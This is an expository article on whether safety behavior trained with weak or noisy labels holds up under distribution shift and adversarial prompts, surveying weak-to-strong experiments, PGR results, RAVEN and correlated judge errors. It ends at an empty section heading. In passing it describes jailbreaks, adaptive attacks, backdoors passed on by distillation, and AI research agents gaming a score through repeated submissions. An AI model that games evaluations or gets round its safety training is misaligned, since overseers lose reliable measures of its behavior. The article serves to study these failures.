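# Robustness of weakly supervised safety behavior under distribution shift and adversarial prompts

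## Weak supervision, trained safety and the two tests it faces

After its initial training, a large language model can continue almost any text, harmful or not, so the companies that release such models train them further to refuse harmful requests and answer truthfully. For this further training, a person or another model labels which answers are good. These labels are often few, and some are wrong. Researchers call training on such labels weak supervision. Safety behavior learned this way is robust if the model still refuses harmful requests and answers truthfully when inputs differ from its training examples and when people try to make it misbehave.

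### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text usually shorter than a word. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes out a single step of generation in equations. The model turns each token of the input into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position from the vectors at that position and the earlier ones. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state, or internal representation, and it typically holds between a thousand and ten thousand numbers. From the last layer's hidden state at the latest position, $s_t$, the model computes one score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

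$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W s_t + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are numbers the model learned in training. The result is the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the step. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it.

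Krishnamurthy points out that once generation starts, the user's prompt is just the beginning of the sequence, with no special status. Training makes a refusal a likely continuation of a certain kind of text, but different preceding text can make it unlikely again.

### How training instills refusal and honesty

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the usual order of training. Pretraining first fits the model to a large body of text, more than 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same parameters on a much smaller, selected dataset. Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and raises the probability of each demonstrated answer. Human experts or a capable model write the demonstrations.

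Preference training uses comparisons instead. A labeler sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model $r(x, y)$, which scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$, so that it predicts the labelers' choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so an answer whose reward is 2 points higher has about an 88% chance of winning the comparison. Reinforcement learning then has the language model write its own answers and shifts it toward those that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly. Under either method, nobody labels answers to most of the prompts the model will receive, so its behavior on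 those prompts is whatever training on the labeled ones happened to produce.

Models were traditionally trained either to comply fully with a request or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's use of this approach and finds it brittle. When two prompts asked for exactly the same information but one sounded slightly more malicious, OpenAI's o3 model answered one in full and refused the other. The replacement method, used in GPT-5, grades the answer instead of the request. It multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so a seriously unsafe answer earns no reward however useful it is. In a controlled comparison, this made answers safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones.

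Honesty needs a different kind of label, because the right behavior depends on what the particular model can do. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) define an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows and admits when it does not know. They could not directly observe what a model knows, so they used its success rate as a proxy. In one version of the method, they sampled several answers to each question from the model. If the share of correct answers reached a threshold, the training target was a correct answer; otherwise, it was a stock admission of ignorance. This method counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Honesty also differs from truthfulness, since a model can honestly report its best belief and still say something false.

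### The weak-to-strong experiment

All of these methods assume a supervisor who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when that assumption fails. They worried about future models whose work, such as a million lines of complicated code, humans could not reliably check. Since such models did not exist, the OpenAI team built an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor.

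The experiment runs as follows for any task with known correct answers:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. Let it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. This is the ceiling model, and it shows what the student could have done with a perfect teacher.

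The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of test questions, the student on 75% and the ceiling model on 85%. The student has closed 15 points of the 25-point gap between supervisor and ceiling, so PGR is 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its errors, would score 0. Because PGR is a ratio, it can be misleading when the gap is small.

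Burns and colleagues propose that a student can outperform its teacher because pretraining has already given the student a good internal representation of the task. The weak labels only have to elicit an ability the student already has. The teacher's particular mistakes may be harder for the student to learn than the task itself.

The team used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, according to the paper's introduction. In the detailed results, however, median PGR was only about 25% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to make confident predictions, even where they contradicted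 the weak label, raised that to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

Results were worst on reward modeling, where the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Extra fine-tuning on the text of the answers, without the preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The weak result matters for safety because much of the safety training for language models relies on a reward model.

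EleutherAI, a group that studies openly available models, replicated the basic effect. It used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to supervise an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and found PGR above zero on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence term helped on only 16 of the 21, which EleutherAI regarded as weak evidence, though it noted that Burns and colleagues saw large benefits from the term mainly with bigger models.

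Results on preference data have since improved a lot. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat preference task. A team of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, on test data that included out-of-distribution examples. The best method also transferred to new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). But the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which encouraged them to game the score. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. So 0.10 is out of date as a limit on what weak supervision can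 do for preferences, but it is doubtful for now that the 0.97 result tells us much about commercial models.

### Two senses of weak supervision

Burns and colleagues call their setting a special type of weakly supervised learning, by which they mean training on unreliable labels in general. Weak supervision therefore has a narrow sense and a wide one. In the narrow sense, a less capable model labels data for a more capable student. In the wide sense, the labels are sparse or fallible and may come from people, rules or AI models of any strength. OpenAI's safe-completion training is weak supervision in the wide sense, because a reasoning model that can see the safety policy writes the example answers and a judge model removes the unsafe ones. The honesty training of Yang and colleagues also fits the wide sense, because its labels come from the model's own record of right and wrong answers.

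The difference affects what we can learn from a failure. A narrow experiment includes a ceiling model, so if the student fails and the ceiling model does not, the weak labels are the likely cause. Commercial safety training has no ceiling model for comparison, so when a jailbreak succeeds against a released chatbot, the fault may lie in the labels, the training method, or how little of the model the training changed. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Most research on attacks concerns commercially trained models, but it is still relevant to weak supervision. If refusals fail after training on the best labels a company could get, there is little reason to expect worse labels to produce more robust refusals. That is an inference, though, and a narrow experiment would be better evidence. A student can also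 acquire a backdoor, as well as wrong labels, from its teacher through distillation, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

Narrow experiments on safety itself are few and small. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) used GPT-2 small to teach GPT-2 medium to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, which is a PGR of 0.181. For toxicity, they trained GPT-1 and GPT-2 models to continue text and measured how toxic the continuations were, so lower is better. The averages were 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. The paper prints a PGR of 0.373, but its own formula gives about 0.63; the printed figure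 is the share of the gap that remained open. The student did better than its supervisor on both tasks, but the models are very old, and sorting prompts is a different skill from refusing them. Ye and colleagues did not test either behavior under a deliberate shift or an attack.

### Shifted data and hostile users

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used in training and the data a model meets later; "off-distribution" describes performance on that later data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) lists three kinds of shift that statisticians distinguish. The inputs may change, as when a model trained to refuse in English receives requests in Zulu. The frequencies of the labels may change, as when harmful requests make up half of a training set but a tiny fraction of real traffic. Finally, the right label for the same input may change,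 as OpenAI intended when it moved to safe completions. Some requests that models were supposed to refuse under its older policy now call for a general, high-level answer.

Training a model to be honest can involve a distribution shift by design. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* describes one aim of weak-to-strong research as training a model on questions that humans can answer so that it tells the truth on questions they cannot. Every question of real interest is then outside the training distribution. Label errors may also matter more on those questions. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a shift can greatly amplify such errors, and that confidently wrong labels sometimes destabilize the student's training.

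Adversarial prompts are harder to withstand, for a reason that a little notation makes plain. Let $\ell(x)$ be 1 if the model gives a harmful answer to prompt $x$ and 0 if it does not. Under a shift to new data $Q$, the quantity of interest is an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\ell(x)]$$

An attacker cares about the worst case over $S$, the set of all prompts that would get the forbidden information if the model complied:

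$$\max_{x \in S} \ell(x)$$

One bad prompt is enough to make this equal to 1. A model that fails on one in every thousand rewordings of a harmful request would be 99.9% safe on average, which would look excellent in a test of distribution shift. But someone who tries rewordings at random has a 63% chance of success within a thousand attempts and a better than 99% chance within five thousand. Real attackers do much better than random because they can watch how the model responds and adjust. An attack designed against a particular defense is called an adaptive attack. A fixed list of old jailbreaks only tests the model on another sample of unusual data, so a model can pass it and still be easy to break.

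The usual measure of robustness to adversarial prompts is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. This rate is of little use alone, because a model that refuses every request would score zero, the best possible result. Evaluations therefore also need to penalize over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

Reinforcement learning against a reward model can also create adversarial pressure. It searches for answers that score highly, and it can find answers that the reward model overrates, just as a jailbreaker finds prompts that trained refusals do not cover. A reward model trained by a weak supervisor could have a high PGR on ordinary test comparisons and still overrate the answers this search finds. Burns and colleagues listed this as an open problem. They had measured how accurately their reward models predicted preferences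 but had not trained a language model against any of them.

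## When a supervisor labels data it does not know

In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, the weak supervisor labeled the same kind of data it had learned from. Human supervisors will sometimes have to label data that is unfamiliar to them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who is used to one type of scan and misreads images from a different machine. Similarly, someone who has spent months rating chatbot answers to everyday questions may have to rate answers about poisons. A supervisor makes more errors on unfamiliar data, and the errors tend to be more systematic, because a gap in the supervisor's knowledge produces the same mistake on every example it affects. A student can often learn the task despite frequent errors, but it tends to copy systematic ones.

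### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly marks 200 of them as harmless. If those 200 are a random sample, nothing in the text of a request indicates that its label is wrong. Among 100 requests about making explosives, roughly 80 will be labeled harmful and 20 harmless. The single rule that best fits those labels is to call all such requests harmful, so with enough data a student trained on these labels can classify all 1,000 requests correctly, even though only 800 were labeled correctly.

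Now suppose the supervisor mislabeled exactly the 200 requests that users framed as fiction. A simple rule then fits every label in the training set: a request is harmful unless it is framed as fiction. The student learns that rule and classifies 80% of requests like these correctly. If half of the harmful requests it receives later are framed as fiction, it will classify 50% of them correctly.

More generally, let $\varepsilon(x)$ be the chance that the supervisor mislabels an input of type $x$. With two possible labels and plenty of data, a student that learns the more common label for each type is right when $\varepsilon(x) < 1/2$ and wrong when $\varepsilon(x) > 1/2$. The supervisor's average accuracy is 80% in both stories, so we cannot use it to predict the student's accuracy.

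Burns and colleagues tested this in a simplified experiment. They trained linear classifiers on hidden states from a model in the GPT-4 family as it read science questions. Each supervisor could use only some of the numbers in a hidden state. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly, and it hardly improved on its supervisors. The team then took correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. Finally, the team added random flips to one supervisor's labels. The student trained on them removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, so its accuracy was roughly that supervisor's original accuracy.

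They also tested an extreme case on their language tasks, adding a sentence with the supervisor's label to every prompt so that the student could reproduce the labels just by reading them. Average PGR, the share of the performance gap between supervisor and ceiling model that the student closes, fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the extra training term that encourages confident predictions, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. This setup is artificial, but a very capable model may be good at predicting what a human rater will say, which would make human mistakes easy to learn too.

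Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, put the same idea into an equation for linear students. They split a supervisor's error $e$ into a part the student can represent, $Pe$, and a part it cannot, $Qe$. In the simplest case, the mean squared errors are:

$$\text{supervisor: } \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } A + \|Pe\|^2$$

Here $A$ is the error the student would have with perfect labels. The student filters out $Qe$ and inherits $Pe$ in full. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. So choosing the supervisor with the most accurate labels can be a mistake.

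In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) found a similar asymmetry in ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks its estimates toward zero to avoid fitting noise. If the supervisor shrank its estimates too little and so fitted noise, a student that shrinks them further can beat it. If the supervisor shrank them too much, it lost part of the real pattern, and no student of this type can beat it. However, their student lacks the pretrained knowledge that is a large language model's main advantage.

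### A change in the share of unusual cases

Data can be unfamiliar even when it only contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyzes how this affects a student. A spurious correlation is a link between the right answer and some feature that does not determine it. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can often tell them apart by the background. A camel in a meadow belongs to the minority group, where this shortcut fails.

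Liu and colleagues' result depends on $\eta_\ell$, the minority share in the labeled data that the supervisor learned from, and $\eta_u$, the minority share in the unlabeled data that the supervisor then labels for the student. They model both supervisor and student as linear regressions on fixed pretrained features, and assume that the supervisor's features mix up animal and background more than the student's do.

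The formula is easiest to read when the two models represent backgrounds in completely different ways and unlabeled data is plentiful. Apart from a common factor, the errors on a test set with minority share $\eta_t$ are then:

$$\text{supervisor: } p + s(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } 1 + s(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)^2$$

Here $p$, which is at least 2, grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of backgrounds, and $s$ measures how different the two groups are in that representation. The student has an advantage of $p - 1$ because it does not need all the background features, but it also has a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between $\eta_u$ and $\eta_\ell$.

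The square comes from how regression errors grow away from the center of the training data. If the fitted slope is slightly off, the error grows in proportion to the distance from that center, so the squared error grows with the square of the distance. The supervisor's center depends on $\eta_\ell$, but the data it labels for the student is centered on $\eta_u$. The student has no matching background feature that could account for this error, so the error ends up in what it learns about the animals.

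With $\eta_\ell = 0.4$, $\eta_u = 0.1$, $p = 2$, $s = 20$ and a balanced test set, the supervisor's error is $2 + 20 \times 0.01 = 2.2$ and the student's is $1 + 20 \times 0.09 = 2.8$. The student is worse than its supervisor, and more unlabeled data would not help. If $\eta_u$ were 0.4, the student's error would be 1. When the two models' background features overlap, the best value of $\eta_u$ can differ from $\eta_\ell$, so matching the two shares is only a rule of thumb.

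Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets, training only a final classifier on top of pretrained vision models. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, its students did better as the unlabeled data became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data, its students gained most from unlabeled data that was equally imbalanced, and adding minority examples made them worse. Developers who find a blind spot in a safety dataset may respond by collecting more prompts of the neglected kind, but training on those prompts could make the student worse if the same supervisor labels them. This is a guess from image experiments, and nobody seems to have tested it on refusals.

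Their remedy needs no information about which examples belong to the minority. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they keep the part of the data on which the student is most confident and retrain the student on it with a different loss, the generalized cross-entropy:

$$\frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability the student assigns to the supervisor's label. The ordinary loss, $-\log p_y$, grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero, so a label with very low $p_y$ strongly affects the student's training. The generalized loss never exceeds $1/q$, which limits the damage a wrong label can do.

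Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on a dataset of faces to 11.7% on a dataset of objects against misleading backgrounds. I would normally be suspicious of a method that discards the examples a model is unsure about, because in safety work those may be the ones that matter.

When the supervisor's data is imbalanced and the unlabeled data is balanced, the selection tends to drop minority examples, which brings $\eta_u$ back toward $\eta_\ell$. But accuracy rose for the worst-served group as well as overall, with relative gains for that group of between 3.8% and 21.1% on the three image datasets that have one.

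### Corrupted photographs

Jeon and colleagues changed the images that the supervisor labeled. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier trained on clean photographs from the ImageNet collection. It labeled photographs altered by one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur or digital noise. The student, a stronger pretrained vision model called DINO, trained on those labels and was then tested on images with the same corruption, so only the supervisor had to handle a kind of image it had not trained on.

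On clean images, the student closed about 74% of the gap to the ceiling model. Averaged over two versions of the experiment, it did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 corruption types. It did worse on 6 types when the supervisor was AlexNet as downloaded, and on 14 when the team had retrained the supervisors' final layer.

The student was usually only slightly less accurate than the retrained supervisors. Under impulse noise, for example, the supervisors were right 4.0% of the time, the student 3.4% and the ceiling model 38.3%. The difference between student and supervisors was largest under glass blur, where the figures were 9.6%, 7.8% and 31.8%. A supervisor that is wrong on 96% of images gives a student little to learn from, so a poor result is unsurprising. Still, the ceiling model's accuracy shows that the student could have learned to recognize many of these images. On all 11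 types, the gap between the supervisors and the ceiling model was more than 20 points, and the student recovered none of it.

### RAVEN

Supervisors that perform almost equally well on familiar data can differ a lot on unfamiliar data. Jeon and colleagues saw this among copies of one model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Their method, RAVEN, tries to exploit the differences by learning how much weight each supervisor deserves. It minimizes this loss:

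$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\Big(f_s(x),\ \sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta_i f_i(x)\Big), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{M} \theta_i = 1$$

The student's predicted probabilities are $f_s(x)$, those of supervisor $i$ are $f_i(x)$, and $\theta_i$ is that supervisor's weight. CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the student gives high probability to the labels favored by the weighted blend. For classification, training goes as follows:

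1. Find the examples on which all supervisors give the same label. Train the student on these alone, with every weight fixed at $1/M$. This warm-up takes between 10% and 50% of the training run.
2. Switch to the full dataset and let the weights change. At each step, update both the student and the weights to reduce the loss, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

The supervisors themselves never change. Nor does the method use any correct labels to set the weights, so it is worth looking at what moves them. For a fixed student, the loss is a weighted sum of one cost per supervisor:

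$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \theta_i C_i, \qquad C_i = -\mathbb{E}_x \sum_k f_i(x)[k]\, \log f_s(x)[k]$$

The cost $C_i$ is low when supervisor $i$ agrees with the student. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the student always gives 90% probability to its predicted label. A supervisor that agrees with the student on 80% of examples has a cost of about 0.55, and one that agrees on 60% has a cost of about 0.98. Weight therefore moves to the first supervisor, whether or not its labels are correct.

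This is circular, since the student learned to label from the supervisors. The warm-up is meant to give it a decent start, on the theory that unanimous labels are more often correct. Without it, the student could favor whichever supervisor's labels were closest to its own untrained guesses. Jeon and colleagues also argue mathematically that the weight will go to the best supervisor, but they assume that the supervisors' average tends to agree with the best one.

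That assumption seems to have held up fairly well in the image experiments. RAVEN usually gave the highest weight to the most accurate supervisor, and it did slightly better than a student trained only on the best supervisor's labels, with an average PGR of 16.1% against 15.0%. When RAVEN favored the wrong supervisor, the supervisors' accuracies were more spread out than usual, which is when the choice matters most.

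On the corrupted photographs, RAVEN cut the number of corruption types on which the student did worse than its supervisor from 14 of 19 to 2. Most of the gains were tiny, and PGR stayed below 5% on 16 types. On three collections of images with natural shifts, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations, average PGR rose from 1.8% with one supervisor to 10.4% with three equally weighted ones and 16.1% with RAVEN, so much of the benefit came from using three supervisors instead of one.

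Results on text were better. With a small Qwen model supervising a 7-billion-parameter one on product reviews from unfamiliar reviewers, PGR rose from 30% to 86%. Even the ordinary student had beaten its supervisor on every shifted text task, so weak supervision does not always collapse as it did in the corruption experiment.

### From helpfulness to harmlessness

The experiment closest to safety training used human preference data from Anthropic, in which people chose the more helpful answer in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. Jeon and colleagues trained reward models with half a billion parameters on the helpfulness judgments and used them to label harmlessness pairs. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter student on those labels through direct preference optimization.

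*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that reward models trained only on helpfulness judged harmlessness significantly worse than chance. A helpful answer to a request for poison is harmful, so a supervisor that has learned to prefer helpful answers can prefer the harmful answer to the harmless one. This would be a systematic error, with $\varepsilon(x)$ above one half.

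RAVEN needed a change for this task, because supervisor weights do not appear in the usual preference loss. The modified version blends the supervisors' reward scores and turns them into a probability $\beta_c$ that the chosen answer $y_c$ really is better than the rejected answer $y_r$. It then uses that probability to scale the two halves of the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta_c \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - (1-\beta_c) \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

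Here $\pi$ is the student and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before this training. The loss depends mostly on the chosen answer when the supervisors are nearly certain, and about equally on both answers when they are undecided.

GPT-4o judged whether the trained model's answer or a comparison answer was more harmless. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won. The small model had a win rate of 59.82% and the ceiling model 66.98%, so the gap to close was 7.16 points.

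| Training labels | Win rate, shifted | PGR, shifted | Win rate, no shift | PGR, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 61.38 | 21.8% | 61.49 | 23.3% |
| Three supervisors, equal weights | 62.73 | 40.6% | 61.43 | 22.5% |
| RAVEN, three supervisors | 64.04 | 58.9% | 63.60 | 52.8% |

The ordinary student gained $61.38 - 59.82 = 1.56$ points, or 21.8% of the gap. RAVEN gained 4.22 points, or 58.9%. Without the shift, when the supervisors had learned from harmlessness judgments, the ordinary student closed 23.3% of the gap, so the shift seems at first to have barely reduced the share it closed.

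However, the shifted run had three times as much training data, and Jeon and colleagues attribute its higher scores to this. The extra data may have hidden a real loss from the shift. The experiment therefore does not show whether labels from a supervisor unfamiliar with the data hurt harmlessness as they hurt image recognition. Repeating the comparison with equal amounts of data would settle this and would not be hard to do.

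The baselines are also a little strange. The small model and the ceiling model each have the same win rate in both conditions, although a supervisor trained on helpfulness should differ from one trained on harmlessness. The differences are also small for a test set of 1,000 prompts. If each win rate comes from a single pass over that set, chance alone would move it by about 1.5 points, roughly the ordinary student's whole gain.

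Jeon and colleagues do not report the accuracy of their supervisors' harmlessness labels, which is the most important missing measurement. The result of Bai and colleagues suggests that the supervisors would be worse than chance. If they were, the student should have become more harmful, but it did not. The supervisors may have judged harm better than expected, or GPT-4o's verdicts may partly reflect the general quality of an answer. Until someone checks the labels, it is hard to say what labeling errors the student overcame.

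### When the supervisors are wrong together

RAVEN can only choose among labels that at least one supervisor gives. If all three supervisors label the more detailed answer to a dangerous question as better, any weighted average of their labels is the same wrong label. Because the supervisors agree, the example also counts as easy, so the student learns the mistake during the warm-up, before it sees examples on which the supervisors disagree.

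A blind spot shared by only two of the three supervisors could be nearly as bad. The affected examples would stay out of the warm-up, but the weights are still equal when the student first trains on them, so the two mistaken supervisors outvote the third. As the student comes to agree with the majority, the loss on the third supervisor's labels rises and that supervisor's weight falls. If such cases are common enough, RAVEN ends up giving almost no weight to the only supervisor that was right. The student's pretrained knowledge might counteract this, as it does in other weak-to-strong experiments, but the loss does not guarantee that it will.

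In the harmlessness experiment, all the supervisors had the same architecture and had learned from the same helpfulness data. Different random seeds would not obviously make up for a gap in that data. On images, Jeon and colleagues also tried supervisors that differed in architecture or training data. In each case, RAVEN still beat the alternatives on average, with a PGR of about 10%.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might think. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people taken as the correct answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been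 wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. People disagree about many of the items, but that difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Standard ways of reweighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

The problem also affects safety judgments. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of answers from a safety preference dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The average correlation between their errors was $\bar\rho = 0.60$. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

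$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.60} \approx 1.4$$

The three judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Adding five weaker models, all small and open, to a panel of six frontier models raised the equivalent number from about 2.0 to 3.1 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 67.3% to 71.3%.

Li and Cai prove that more unlabeled data cannot expose a mistake that all supervisors share. Each supervisor's label is the truth plus an error, $g_i = f + e_i$. If the truth were $f + h$ and every error were $e_i - h$, the labels would not change. Comparing the labels can therefore show how the supervisors' errors differ, but not what they have in common, so some correct labels are necessary. For linear students, the number needed to choose good weights depends on how many supervisors there are and how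 noisy the labels are, and does not grow with the size of the student's representation.

*Trust Functions* uses correct labels in another way. It trains a small network on a dataset with known answers to predict, from the supervisor's hidden state, whether the supervisor's answer is correct. It then applies the network to a new dataset and keeps only the labels that look most reliable. For general-knowledge questions, the paper trained the network on one multiple-choice dataset and used it on five others. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student, the selected labels gave 101% of the improvement that correct labels would have given, compared with 87% for randomly selected labels and 75% for labels on which two supervisors agreed. With a 13-billion-parameter OLMo student, the figures were 96% for the selected labels, 12% for random ones and 39% for agreed ones. Agreement therefore beat random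 selection with one student but not the other, so it can be a useful filter but is not dependable.

The trust network generalized well to new datasets in the same format but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Moving from helpfulness to harmlessness would keep the format, a choice between two answers, but change what makes an answer right. The experiments in *Trust Functions* cover general knowledge, mathematics and chess, so they do not show whether a supervisor's hidden states could be used to detect its mistakes about harm.

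## When the trained model meets data it was not trained on

A student can fail on new data even when its supervisor labeled the training data well, because the same labels often fit more than one rule. Suppose the student is a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs of answers, and in 9,950 of them the less harmful answer is also the one that opens with an apology. A student that learns to prefer the apology rather than the harmless answer will score about 99.5% on test pairs from the same source. It could do worse than chance on a dataset where the harmless answers offer a helpline number and the harmful ones open with "I'm sorry to hear that".

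Correct labels help only through the 50 pairs on which the rules disagree, and a student can ignore so few examples and still fit the data very well. A weak supervisor that itself uses the apology rule will mislabel those 50 pairs. Narrow data and weak labels can therefore each produce this failure. Comparing the student with a ceiling model trained on the same narrow data can separate the two causes.

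### Training on one preference dataset and testing on another

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran this comparison on reward models, using weak supervision in the narrow sense. They used three datasets of helpfulness judgments (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three of harmlessness judgments (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). For each dataset, they trained the supervisor on half of the training data, then had it label the other half for the student with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that the first answer is better. They tested the student, without further training, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category.

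A Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised a Llama model with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion supervised a Qwen model with 8 billion. These supervisors labeled only the kind of data they had been trained on, unlike those in Jeon and colleagues' experiments.

Le and colleagues measure results in percentage points of accuracy, partly because PGR can exceed 1,000% when supervisor and ceiling model are nearly tied. Let $A_w(S, E)$ be the accuracy on dataset $E$ of a supervisor trained on dataset $S$, and $A_m(S, E)$ the accuracy of its student. For a new dataset $T$, the three measures are:

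$$\text{gain on source data} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)$$

$$\text{gain on new data} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

$$\text{net transfer} = \text{gain on new data} - \max\big(0,\ A_w(S,S) - A_m(S,S)\big)$$

Net transfer penalizes a student that improves on other data by getting worse on the data it was trained on. In SEAM, one of the methods tested, the strong model writes reasons for and against each answer's quality, and the weak model makes the final choice. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but fell 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3, so its net transfer was −5.72.

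With ordinary weak-to-strong training on Anthropic Harmless, the Llama student gained 3.09 points over its supervisor on that dataset, 1.97 on PKU-SafeRLHF and nothing on RAIL. The Qwen student gained 1.48, 2.05 and 0.52. In all 12 harmlessness transfers, the ordinary student did at least as well as its supervisor on the new data. That sounds fairly reassuring, but the supervisor's accuracy may also have dropped on the new data, and a gain over a bad supervisor is not worth much. The accuracies of the Llama models give a better picture:

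| Trained on | Tested on | Supervisor | Student | Correct labels, same training dataset | Correct labels, tested dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.75 | 92.72 | 92.64 | 89.28 |
| Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 88.49 | 88.49 | 90.24 | 91.06 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless | 61.58 | 64.23 | 64.88 | 72.54 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL | 76.98 | 79.24 | 81.19 | 91.06 |
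| RAIL | Anthropic Harmless | 68.62 | 71.06 | 70.23 | 72.54 |
| RAIL | PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.62 | 95.66 | 96.48 | 89.28 |

The last two columns give scores for two large Llama models, one trained on the correct labels of the student's training dataset and the other on those of the test dataset. In the fourth row, the student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF beats its supervisor by 2.26 points on RAIL but trails a model trained on RAIL by 11.82.

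### How much of the loss comes from weak labels

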